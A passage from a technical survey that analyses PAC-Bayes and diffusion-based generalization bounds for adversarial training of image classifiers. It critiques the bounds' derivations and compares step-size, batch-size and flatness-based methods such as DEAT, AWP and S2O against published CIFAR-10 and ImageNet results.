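With a = s² = 1, α = 0.1 and b = 128, the variance is about 0.0004, so w keeps fluctuating around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Doubling α or halving b doubles the variance.

A stochastic differential equation describes the same motion in continuous time. Its drift term pulls the weights toward the minimum, and its diffusion term moves them randomly. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, the weights settle into a Gaussian stationary distribution around the minimum. The covariance matrix Σ of this distribution replaces the variance above.

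Sun and colleagues extend this description to PGD training in four steps:

1. The attack starts from a perturbation of zero and takes K gradient steps of size α, the same step size as for the weights. To first order in α, the perturbation is Kα times the input gradient averaged over the batch.
2. They insert this perturbation into the weight update and expand the result in powers of α.
3. They choose the drift and the diffusion to match the mean and variance of one update.
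4. For the loss they take ½(w − x)ᵀA(w − x), up to a constant. Here w is the vector of all weights, A is the Hessian, and the example x is Gaussian with covariance BBᵀ.

This gives

dw = −( A + (K + ½)αA² )·w dt + √(α/b)·AB dZ

where dZ is standard Gaussian noise and each update takes a time α. In a direction with curvature a, the variance settles at

αs² / ( 2ab · (1 + (K + ½)αa) )

This is the earlier formula divided by an extra factor, to which the attack contributes Kαa. Sun and colleagues summarize it by writing Σ as α/(2b) times a matrix. The variance is proportional to 1/b but not to α, because the extra factor also contains α. With a = 1 and K = 10, raising α from 0.01 to 0.30 multiplies the variance by only 8, whereas dividing b by 30 multiplies it by 30.

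### From the scatter to the bound

The stationary distribution serves as the posterior Q. The prior P is a Gaussian with variance v₀ in every direction around some point w₀, and it stands for the random weights before training. With probability at least 1 − p,

gap ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/p) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) )

For two Gaussians the KL divergence has a simple form. Let r be the posterior variance in one direction divided by the prior variance v₀. If w* is the minimum that training reaches, then

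KL(Q‖P) = ‖w* − w₀‖²/(2v₀) + Σ ½(r − 1 − ln r)

The sum has one term per weight, and in this model only r depends on α/b.

Suppose a larger α/b multiplies every r by c. The logarithms then lower the divergence by ½ ln c per weight, and the terms with r raise it. Whether the divergence rises or falls overall depends on the average of r. Sun and colleagues reason that the logarithms outweigh the terms with r because a network has so many weights, but adding weights adds equally many terms of each kind. A small increase in α/b tightens the bound only if r averages less than 1, meaning that the average posterior variance is below the prior variance. The paper's appendix contains this condition in another form, but the theorem and the practical advice omit it. For a doubling of α/b, the average of r has to start below 0.69.

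The table shows the divergence per weight when r is the same in every direction. The last column gives the bound for 11 million weights, about the size of an 18-layer residual network, with 50,000 examples and p = 5%. This bound assumes that training ends at the center of the prior, which is the most favorable case.

| r | Divergence per weight | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.81 | 14.1 |
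| 0.02 | 1.47 | 12.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 9.4 |

Doubling α/b from r = 0.01 lowers the bound from 14.1 to 12.7, as Sun and colleagues predict. Doubling it from r = 2 raises the bound from 4.1 to 9.4. For a loss of at most 1, all of these values except the one at r = 1 are vacuous. The bound drops below 1 only if r is between about 0.82 and 1.20 and the weights hardly move during training. If each weight ends up one prior standard deviation from where it started, the distance term alone puts the bound at 7.4.

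Sun and colleagues measure neither of the two variances, but by a very rough estimate, r is near the turning point. For the usual logarithmic loss, s² equals a in every direction if the network's predicted probabilities are correct. Without the attack factor, the variance is then α/(2b), or 0.0004 for α = 0.1 and b = 128. A common rule for random initialization gives most weights in an 18-layer residual network a variance of 2/4,608, which is also about 0.0004. So r would be close to 1, and tripling α would loosen the bound.

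Real networks probably stay further below the prior variance, because training stops before the weights settle. At α = 0.1, the weights need about 100,000 updates to settle along a direction with curvature 0.0001, and the usual CIFAR-10 schedule has 78,000. Until they settle, the variance grows by α²s²/b with every update, so it depends on the length of training, which the stationary formula leaves out.

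Measurements in ordinary training also don't match the formula. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) reports that the variance of the trained weights rose with the step size but hardly changed with the batch size. If adversarial training behaves the same way, α and b don't act through their ratio, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

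The bound also covers only the gap. As in the earlier PAC-Bayes example, the noise raises the average training loss too, here by about αs²/(4b) in each direction. Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, show that in adversarial training with weak attacks, the average robust training loss near a local minimum likewise exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to α/b. They see this as an advantage, because a model that strays further from a sharp minimum leaves it sooner and may find a flatter one. This argument for noise doesn't rely on the KL term. In both analyses a larger α/b raises the training loss near a minimum, and a bound on the gap alone can't show whether that increase is worthwhile.

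### The attack in the model

The perturbation radius ε does not appear in Σ, the divergence or the bound. PGD clips each perturbation to the allowed range, but the derivation drops the clipping and lets the perturbation grow in proportion to Kα. The bound is therefore the same at a radius of 2/255 as at 8/255, although Wei and colleagues found much milder robust overfitting at the smaller radius.

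The modeled attack differs from PGD in other ways too. It uses the gradient itself, whereas PGD uses its sign. It also averages over the batch, so every image in the batch gets the same perturbation. In the theorem, α is the step size for both the weights and the attack, so a larger α means a stronger attack. In practice people set the two step sizes separately, often to 0.1 for the weights and 2/255 (about 0.008) for the attack.

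The approximation gets the effect of the attack wrong even within the quadratic model. With a single weight, we can compute the updates exactly. K attack steps multiply the gradient by (1 + αa)^K, so each update moves w a fraction f = αa(1 + αa)^K of the way toward the batch average. The variance settles at f/(2 − f) times s²/(a²b). The table uses a = s² = 1 and α = 0.1.

| | Variance × b, by the formula | Variance × b, exactly |
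|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| Ten attack steps | 0.024 | 0.149 |

The attack nearly triples the variance, though by the formula it should halve it. The attack strengthens both the pull toward the minimum, which lowers the variance, and the noise, which raises it. The increase in noise has the larger effect, but the approximation leaves it out. So we can't use the formula to determine whether a stronger attack tightens or loosens the bound.

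The quadratic loss brings problems of its own. It treats an example as a vector with as many entries as there are weights, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the network has millions of weights. It also has no upper limit, and the PAC-Bayes bound requires one. Finally, the stationary distribution assumes a constant step size and endless training, so the number of steps drops out and the bound can't describe how overfitting develops. (Later bounds follow the variance through the cuts in step size.)

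The advice may still be right. In the model, noise scatters the weights, and more scatter brings the posterior closer to a wide prior. But the theorem offers little support for the advice in real adversarial training, so the case for it there depends mostly on experiments.

### Experiments on step size

Sun and colleagues trained Preact-ResNet-18, SENet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They tested step sizes from 0.01 to 0.50, listed results for 14 values up to 0.30, and averaged three runs for each. The table gives robust test accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack for plain PGD training.

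| Step size | Preact-ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.11% | 43.38% | 40.34% |
| 0.03 | 46.61% | 47.19% | 42.42% |
| 0.10 | 47.21% | 48.36% | 45.84% |
| 0.20 | 49.04% | 49.36% | 47.94% |
| 0.30 | 50.01% | 50.83% | 48.76% |

Accuracy rises by 6 to 8 points over the whole range of step sizes. Sun and colleagues found that popular architectures differ by only about 3 points, so comparing two methods at different step sizes can easily be misleading. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if accuracy rises with every increase in step size, was 0.965 for Preact-ResNet, 0.998 for SENet and 0.988 for VGG. Kendall's rank correlation, a stricter measure based on pairwise comparisons, was between 0.907 and 0.982.

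On average, each doubling of the step size adds between 1.2 and 1.7 points. The bound predicts roughly this pattern at small r, where each doubling lowers the divergence by nearly the same amount. But many other explanations would predict a similar curve.

The correlations also depend heavily on the choice of step sizes. Nine of the 14 listed values are 0.03 or less, well below the usual starting value of 0.1. With steps that small, a network may have learned less by the end of training. Sun and colleagues report test accuracy instead of the generalization gap, arguing that large networks fit their training data easily even under attack. This is doubtful for adversarial training, since an 18-layer network in PRBench classified only about 74% of its attacked training images correctly after PGD training. Higher test accuracy can therefore come from a better fit to the training data, with no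 change in the gap.

Above a step size of 0.1, the results of Sun and colleagues conflict with those of Rice and colleagues. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the Preact-ResNet of Sun and colleagues gained 2.8 points of accuracy, while the best robust test error of Rice and colleagues rose from 46.7% to 48.7%. The two groups may have tested different checkpoints. Rice and colleagues used the best one, which had an accuracy of about 53% at a step size of 0.1. The 47.21% that Sun and colleagues report is closer to what such networks reach at the end of training. If Sun and colleagues tested the final checkpoint, a large step size may reduce robust overfitting without improving the best checkpoint, and early stopping would then remove most of its advantage.

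Weight decay is another possible cause, because it shrinks the weights at each update in proportion to α. With a fixed decay coefficient, a step size of 0.30 shrinks them 30 times as much per update as a step size of 0.01. A sweep over α alone can't separate this effect from that of gradient noise.

### DEAT

Sun and colleagues think α/b can't be raised much directly, because smaller batches slow training and too large a step size keeps it from converging. Their algorithm, Diffusion Enhanced Adversarial Training (DEAT), is designed to enlarge the gradient noise instead. It adapts a method Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 for ordinary training.

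DEAT keeps two running averages of the gradient, one over the odd-numbered updates and one over the even-numbered ones. With the default settings, and with g_t for the batch gradient at update t, the rule is

h_t = 0.8·h_{t−2} + 0.2·g_t

w ← w − (α/√5)·(2h_t − h_{t−1})

If the two averages have independent noise of equal variance, the combination 2h_t − h_{t−1} has 4 + 1 = 5 times that variance, but its mean is still approximately the mean gradient. Sun and colleagues conclude that DEAT has larger gradient noise than plain PGD training and therefore a tighter bound.

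The conclusion doesn't follow, even in the paper's quadratic model. Σ depends on how far the noise in one batch moves the weights in total, over all later updates. DEAT counts h_t twice in one update and subtracts it once in the next, which cancels half of the enlarged noise. Over time, each batch gradient moves the weights by α/√5, or 0.45α, compared with α in the plain algorithm. Where the curvature is low, the stationary variance is therefore about 0.45 times that of plain training at the same α. The proof treats the noise in successive updates as independent, so it leaves out this cancellation.

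DEAT did raise robust test accuracy, though, at every listed step size and on all three networks, with almost no extra computation. At a step size of 0.1, it gained 1.63 points on Preact-ResNet, 1.93 on SENet and 1.90 on VGG. At 0.30, the gains were 2.49, 2.07 and 0.57 points. Averaged over all step sizes, the gains were 1.22, 1.21 and 1.11 points.

Sun and colleagues also plotted training and test accuracy for one step size per network. On Preact-ResNet and SENet, DEAT did no better than plain training on the attacked training images but better on the test images, so the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. The cause remains unclear because DEAT changes the effective step size and the averaging over time as well as the short-term noise. Only a comparison that matched the first two could isolate the effect of the noise.

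### Experiments on batch size

Sun and colleagues didn't vary the batch size in their main sweep because they thought small batches would take too much compute. Their claim about the ratio α/b therefore depends on other people's experiments.

Cao and colleagues trained wide 28-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, gradient descent without momentum, and a starting step size of 0.1. The table shows their results at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust validation accuracy. The number of updates follows from the batch size and the epochs, which numbered 350 for the two smaller batches and 400 for the largest.

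| Batch size | Updates | Clean accuracy, best | AutoAttack accuracy, best | AutoAttack accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 17,000 | 78.36% | 37.32% | 33.84% |
| 2,048 | 8,500 | 71.11% | 35.89% | 35.86% |
| 4,096 | 4,900 | 65.98% | 34.09% | 34.13% |

The best robust accuracy falls as the batch grows, in line with the advice to keep α/b large. But clean accuracy falls much faster, and Cao and colleagues observed high training error with large batches at this radius. The large-batch networks seem to have learned too little, perhaps because they had so few updates. Robust overfitting shows the opposite of the trend the diffusion bound suggests. The network with the noisiest gradients dropped 3.5 points of robust accuracy between its best and final checkpoints, and the other two dropped none. At a radius of 3/255, the drops were 0.1, 1.4 and 0.1 points, with no clear trend.

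The same experiments also add randomness without changing the total batch size. Sixteen agents each train their own copy of the network on batches of 128 and regularly average their weights with their neighbors'. One version of this scheme reached 45.16% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.89% for a single network trained on batches of 2,048. Near a minimum, disagreement among the agents scatters the weights further, by an amount proportional to α². But Cao and colleagues attribute much of the advantage at 8/255 to lower training error, so this result too reflects how well the networks fit their training data.

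*LipShiFT* (2025) studies a vision transformer with certified robustness, meaning that a proof guarantees the prediction for every allowed perturbation. Among batch sizes from 128 to 2,048, the smallest gave the best clean and certified accuracy and the largest gave the worst. The most robust model used a step size of 0.0005. Larger step sizes, up to 0.005, did worse, and training did not converge at 0.0001. A theory based on α/b predicts the batch-size result but not the step-size result.

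The preferred batch size changes when training uses generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 5 million generated images for CIFAR-10 and compared five batch sizes at the same starting step size. The largest, 2,048, gave the best robust accuracy, even though it had the smallest α/b.

Earlier experiments without extra data favored smaller batches, but not always the smallest. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) tested four batch sizes on two architectures for 110 epochs and found that 128 worked well on CIFAR-10. Changing the step size in proportion to the batch size helped at the other batch sizes, which supports the ratio as a rule of thumb. On ImageNet, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that batches of 1,024 or 2,048 raised robust accuracy by about one point over the default of 4,096, while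 512 and 8,192 did slightly worse than the default.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) is a sharper test because it changed the step size together with the batch size. It multiplied the step size by b/256 for batches above 256 and left it unchanged for smaller ones, so going from 128 to 512 doubled α and halved α/b. Robust accuracy rose by 0.88 points, whereas the diffusion bound at small r would predict a fall. With additional unlabeled images, batches of 1,024 beat all smaller ones by at least 0.66 points. The ratio can't explain that difference either, because α/b is the same for every batch size from 256 upward under this rule.

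The training loss that the bound on the gap omits could explain why extra data favors large batches. In the PAC-Bayes bound with the free parameter λ, each weight adds (r − 1 − ln r)/(2λ) to the bound on the gap and ½av₀r to the average training loss. The sum is smallest at

r = 1 / (1 + λav₀)

A larger training set allows a larger λ. If λav₀ grows from 20 to 200, the best r falls from about 0.05 to 0.005, which requires a smaller α/b. More data reduces the benefit of noise but leaves its harm unchanged. The bounds are vacuous at such values of r, so this argument is a plausible explanation rather than a prediction.

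Besides affecting noise in the weights, batch size sets the number of updates and can change the attack. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that adversarial examples get weaker when an attack computes them in larger batches, whether it averages or sums the loss over the batch. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch, also makes each image's perturbation depend on the other images in the batch. A network trained with large batches may therefore face a weaker attack, which could by itself lower its robust test accuracy.

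The ratio α/b is also specific to plain gradient descent. For the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) proposes a step size proportional to √b. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this rule matched the course of small-batch training more closely than a step size proportional to b did, although the final validation accuracies were similar. Even for plain gradient descent, proportional scaling eventually fails. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), an overview of ordinary training, reports that generalization can get worse once the gradient noise is too small, unless another form of regularization compensates.

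## Flatness and weight noise

Weight noise lowers the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound but raises the training loss, especially where the curvature is high. The diffusion bound covers only the reduction in KL divergence. Work on flatness focuses on the increase in loss and on finding weights where that increase is small.

### Splitting the PAC-Bayes bound

Let R(w) be the robust training error at weights w, and let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, start from a bound that Neyshabur and colleagues had used for ordinary training. With probability at least 1 − p,

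average robust test error of w + u ≤ R(w) + ( E[R(w + u)] − R(w) ) + 4·√( (KL + ln(2n/p)) / n )

The first term measures how well the network fits its attacked training images. The second is the average rise in robust training error when we add the noise, and this rise is small at a flat minimum. The third is the complexity term. The left side describes noisy copies of the network, not the trained network.

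For a smooth loss, the second term depends on the curvature and hardly at all on the slope. If the slope in some direction is 3, noise of +0.01 raises the loss by 0.03 and noise of −0.01 lowers it by 0.03. Both are equally likely, so these changes cancel on average. The second term is therefore about σ²/2 times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, as in the earlier PAC-Bayes example.

With a prior centered at zero, the KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Wu, Xia and Wang set σ = c‖w‖ for a fixed c, so the divergence is 1/(2c²) whatever the weights are. (The paper prints 1/(2c), which is apparently a slip.) They conclude that flatness bounds the gap. This choice of σ makes the prior depend on the trained weights, which is not allowed, but a proof can cover a grid of possible values of σ and loosen the bound only slightly.

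A constant complexity term can still be very large. With 50,000 examples and p = 5%, it falls below 1 only if c is at least 0.0127. In a network with 11 million weights, noise at that level is about 42 times as long as the weight vector and would erase everything the network had learned. At any noise level low enough to preserve what the network learned, the bound is vacuous. It favors flat minima only in a relative sense, in that the flatter of two networks with the same training error and the same c has the smaller bound.

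### Adversarial weight perturbation

The method that Wu, Xia and Wang derive from this, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the weights as well as the images:

minimize over w: max R(w + v), with the maximum over all v such that ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in every layer l

For each batch, the default version works as follows:

1. Run PGD on the images using the current weights w.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient g_l of their average loss with respect to the weights of each layer.
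3. Displace each layer uphill by v_l = γ‖w_l‖ · g_l/‖g_l‖.
4. Compute the gradient again at w + v, and apply it to the original weights w with step size α.

With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have length 20 moves by 0.1. The extra gradient computation lengthens training by about 8%. Searching longer for the worst v made almost no difference.

The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack for an 18-layer residual network with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

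| Dataset | PGD training, best | PGD training, final | With AWP, best | With AWP, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP cut the drop in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints from 8.4 points to 0.7. It also raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 2.6 points, which early stopping can't do, but that checkpoint's accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.57% to 82.00%. Under AutoAttack, AWP raised the robust accuracy of a wide 34-layer network by 1.4 points with PGD training and 3.1 with TRADES, but by only 0.5 points for a wide 28-layer network that also trained on extra unlabeled images.

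### Average noise in the bound, worst-case noise in the method

The bound contains the average of R(w + u) over random noise u, but AWP minimizes a maximum. Wu, Xia and Wang justify this by noting that an average never exceeds a maximum. That inequality applies only if the region AWP searches contains the noise. If the noise is as short as an AWP displacement, which is 0.005 times the length of the weights, the complexity term is about 8,400 for a network with 11 million weights.

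The average and the maximum also respond to different features of the loss. To first order, the displacement in step 3 raises the batch loss by

γ · Σ_l ‖w_l‖·‖g_l‖

so AWP mainly penalizes steep slopes, which cancel in the average. With γ = 0.005, a layer of length 20 and a gradient of length 0.5 contribute 0.05. Curvature enters at second order, and then mostly along the steepest direction instead of summed over all directions.

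In experiments on a trained network, a random displacement of the weights raised the robust loss noticeably only when it was as long as the weights themselves (γ = 1), while an AWP displacement with γ = 0.005 raised it more. If the loss rose with the square of the distance, the curvature along the AWP direction would have to be at least 40,000 times the average. Training with random displacements hardly improved robust test accuracy for γ up to 0.3, and from 0.6 upward it reduced accuracy because the network no longer fit its training data. The theorem describes random noise, so it explains little of AWP's success.

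The better argument for flatness is that the loss surface sharpens at about the time the robust generalization gap starts to widen. Wu, Xia and Wang moved the weights in random directions, scaling each filter's displacement to the filter's size, and plotted the robust training loss. They reran the attack at every displaced set of weights. Two earlier groups had reused attacks computed for the original weights, which underestimates the robust loss, and had not found the expected link between flatness and the gap. With the usual learning-rate schedule, the surface stayed flat up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, and sharpened afterwards. The gap widened after about epoch 120 with a cosine schedule and after about epoch 175 with a cyclic one, and the surface sharpened correspondingly later.

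This fits robust overfitting far better than the stability bound, which accumulates 95% of its value before the first step-size cut. But it doesn't settle whether sharpness causes the gap or results from it, because Wu, Xia and Wang describe the surface as sharpening immediately after the gap increases. Flatness alone also doesn't guarantee the best robust test accuracy. The early-stopped network had the flattest surface of the methods they compared, but others had better robust test accuracy because it classified only about 60% of its attacked training images correctly.

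### Penalizing the trace of the Hessian

In *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) object that AWP is only loosely connected to its bound. They directly minimize a bound in which the divergence enters as KL/λ, without a square root. The prior variance is v₀ for every weight, but the posterior variance can differ between weights.

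As in the diffusion model, the best compromise between noise and training loss for a weight with curvature h is a posterior variance of v₀/(1 + λhv₀). The noise on that weight then adds ln(1 + λhv₀)/(2λ) to the bound, or approximately ½v₀h when λhv₀ is small. Summing over all weights gives the training objective

R(w) + ‖w‖²/(2λv₀) + (v₀/2) · trace of the Hessian

where R is now the robust training loss. The second term is ordinary weight decay. The third penalizes the trace, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

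The approximation is poor for strongly curved directions. With λ = 50,000, h = 1 and v₀ = 0.001 (the value implied by the best penalty in their ImageNet tests), the penalty for one weight is 0.0005, but the exact value is 0.00004. Where the curvature is positive, the trace still gives an upper bound, but it grows linearly with the curvature, while the exact value grows only logarithmically for large curvatures.

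Computing the trace for a whole network takes too long, and random estimates of it are too noisy for training. Wang, Ding and colleagues therefore penalize only the last layer, for which there is an exact formula. If f is the vector of features entering that layer and p_j is the predicted probability of class j, the trace for one attacked image is

‖f‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j)

With features of length 10 and probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the trace of the last-layer Hessian is 100 × 0.18 = 18. With probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 2. In a small network trained on two-dimensional data, penalizing only the last layer reduced the whole network's Hessian trace almost as much as penalizing all layers did. This is consistent with a theorem for ReLU networks that bounds the largest Hessian contributions in each layer by those in the layer above, times a factor that depends on the weights.

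The main tests used vision transformers pretrained on a larger image collection. On ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the trace penalty raised the larger transformer's accuracy under two of AutoAttack's attacks from 44.1% to 48.8%, while weight averaging reached 44.3% and AWP 44.0%. On CIFAR-10 most of the differences were within the margin of error, and AWP scored highest, at 62.4% against 61.7% for the trace penalty. The penalty slowed training by about 5%, compared with a third for AWP in the same test. Wang, Ding and colleagues report test accuracy and not the generalization gap, so part of the improvement may come from a better fit to the training images.

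### Correlated weight noise

So far the noise on each weight has been independent of the noise on the others. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, allow correlations. Let C_l be the correlation matrix of the noise in layer l. Their bound resembles the spectral-norm bound for deep networks, with two changes:

- It adds −Σ ln det C_l under the square root. This is zero without correlations. Two weights with a correlation of 0.9 contribute −ln(1 − 0.81) = 1.66.
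- It multiplies the weight-norm factor Φ by a quantity that grows when the rows or columns of the noise matrices are strongly correlated.

Jin and colleagues infer that training should reduce the correlations. But both added terms are smallest when the noise is independent, and the analyst chooses the noise in a PAC-Bayes bound. The analyst can therefore get the formula's smallest value for any trained network by choosing independent noise. The bound is a reason to change the network only if the choice of noise has to depend on the network.

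Jin and colleagues make that connection with the Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as Gaussian with a covariance equal to the inverse of the Hessian. For one layer, this inverse approximately splits into two factors, one of which depends only on the layer's input features. Second-order statistics optimization (S2O) takes this factor for the last layer, rescales it so that its diagonal entries are 1, and penalizes the sum of its squared entries on both clean and attacked images. For two features with a correlation of 0.5, the sum is 2.5, compared with 2 for uncorrelated features. The penalty therefore makes the last layer's input features less redundant, which may be useful regardless of how good the bound is.

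The 2026 version reports the gap directly, for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The training and test columns use a 20-step PGD attack.

| Penalty weight | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PGD training) | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 | 47.8% |
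| 0.3 | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

At a weight of 0.1, the gap shrinks by 3.2 points, and 2.3 of these come from better test accuracy. At 0.3, it shrinks by 4.4 points, but 3.0 of these come from a worse fit to the training images. Compared with plain PGD training, accuracy at 0.3 is 1.5 points higher under PGD but lower under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

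S2O helps less when other remedies are already in use. For a wide network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, S2O raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.7% to 54.1% without AWP but lowered it from 56.2% to 55.9% with AWP. Fine-tuning a strong model with S2O on a million generated images raised its accuracy from 61.0% to 61.4%. The gains for transformers were larger on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 2.2 and 3.4 points. In the ImageNet tests of Wang, Ding and colleagues, adding S2O to PGD training improved the larger transformer by 2.1 points at a radius of 4/255 but did not improve the smaller one.

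### Flatness across training methods

If flatness matters in general, it should also separate good from bad models when nobody has optimized it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 18-layer residual networks, using two measures:

- **Average-case flatness** is the mean rise in robust loss over ten random displacements of the weights, with each layer moving by up to half its own length.
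- **Worst-case flatness** is the largest rise they could find by optimizing the displacement and the image perturbations together. Here each layer may move by at most 0.075% of its length.

They measured both quantities on test images and ran the attack on the displaced network. Lower values mean a flatter surface. The table shows some of the models trained for 150 epochs without early stopping, with their error rates under AutoAttack.

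| Method | Test error | Training error | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabeled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (data augmentation) | 54.0% | 47.9% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise | 56.2% | 30.0% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
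| Weight averaging | 60.0% | 10.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| PGD training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all of Stutz and colleagues' models, average-case flatness, the kind in the PAC-Bayes bound, had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss and a rank correlation of 0.87. Worst-case flatness, the kind AWP optimizes, had a Pearson correlation of only 0.54. Stutz and colleagues point out that the worst-case measure depends more on the size of the allowed displacement, which makes methods harder to compare. AWP had better average-case flatness than most methods, but its worst-case flatness was unremarkable. Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat regions, had the best average-case flatness in the table but only a middling test error.

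Most of the advantage of the flatter methods comes from avoiding overfitting late in training. Stutz and colleagues sorted the models into three groups by final test error. The best group averaged 54.3% and the worst 61.0%. When each model's early-stopped checkpoint was used instead, the same two groups averaged 53.6% and 54.4%.

Confidence can also produce part of the correlation. Suppose there are two classes and weight noise changes the margin on an attacked image from 2 to −1. The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31. If the last layer's weights were five times as large, the margins would be 10 and −5, and the loss would rise from almost zero to 5.0. The larger weights would raise the robust loss on misclassified test images about as much, without changing any predictions. A more confident network can therefore appear sharper and have a higher robust loss while making the same errors.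 Stutz and colleagues also found a relationship between flatness and robust error, but it weakens once the average robust loss exceeds about 2.3, the loss of a random guess among ten classes.

### Rescaled weights

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that curvature depends on how the network is parameterized. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but the second derivatives with respect to the first layer fall by a factor of 100. Stutz and colleagues rescaled their PGD-trained network in a similar way. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1,990 originally, 505 after scaling up and 7,936 after scaling down, while its robustness stayed the same.

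AWP and the measures of Stutz and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting each layer's displacement in proportion to its size. A layer that is ten times as large may move ten times as far, which exactly compensates for the lower curvature. The last-layer trace penalty does not adjust for scale. Shrinking the features tenfold and enlarging the last layer tenfold leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. Only the weight decay term discourages this rescaling.

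Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, describes a symmetry that remains even when weight perturbations are measured relative to the size of the weights. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class raises all class scores by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, but the layer's norm can grow without limit. Opazo shows that this affects a measure that multiplies the last-layer trace by ‖W‖², where W is the last-layer weight matrix. The measures of Stutz and colleagues would also change, because they allow larger perturbations when a layer's norm is larger.

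Subtracting the average class vector from each class vector fixes the problem. The correction makes little difference in ordinary training. In five CIFAR-10 networks, the uncorrected measure started 10 to 12% above the corrected one, and weight decay then reduced the difference. The correction matters more when software conventions differ, because setting one class's weights to zero, a standard choice in statistics, doubles the uncorrected measure on average.

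### Flat regions where the network is wrong

The objections so far concern how to measure flatness. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether flatness protects against attacks, and conclude that it does so only locally.

They start from the fact that for the last layer, moving the features is equivalent to moving the weights. If an attack changes the features from f to f + ΔAf, where A is a rotation or reflection, then W(f + ΔAf) = (W + ΔWA)f. The attack thus acts like a displacement of W by a fraction Δ of its length. An attack of radius δ can make Δ at most Lδ/r, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor and r is the smallest length of the features. Expanding the loss in Δ gives

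rise in loss ≤ Δ·‖W‖·‖gradient‖ + ½Δ²·κ + a term of order Δ³

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖f‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j)

Walter and colleagues call κ relative sharpness. For a network at a minimum, they drop the gradient term, so a small κ limits the damage from a small attack.

The formula also shows how a network can be flat where its prediction is wrong. The last factor of κ is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whichever class it predicts. Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack with radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It first rose to a peak, which they identify with the decision boundary, and then fell almost to zero while the image remained misclassified and its loss stayed high. They call these flat, confidently wrong regions the uncanny valley.

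In another experiment, they multiplied the last layer by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. Larger factors made the loss flatter around the original images. Along a weak attack, the loss then stayed nearly constant up to a certain distance and rose sharply after it. For two classes with a margin of 2, multiplying by 5 makes κ about 93 times smaller. But as with the two-pixel classifier, the scaling changes no prediction, so the same perturbations still cause errors.

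Opazo found an error in the step that drops the gradient. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of the individual examples cancel, but they need not be zero. In his counterexample, three examples have the same input, x = 1, but their labels are 1, 1 and 0. The average loss is lowest when the model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times the formula's limit.

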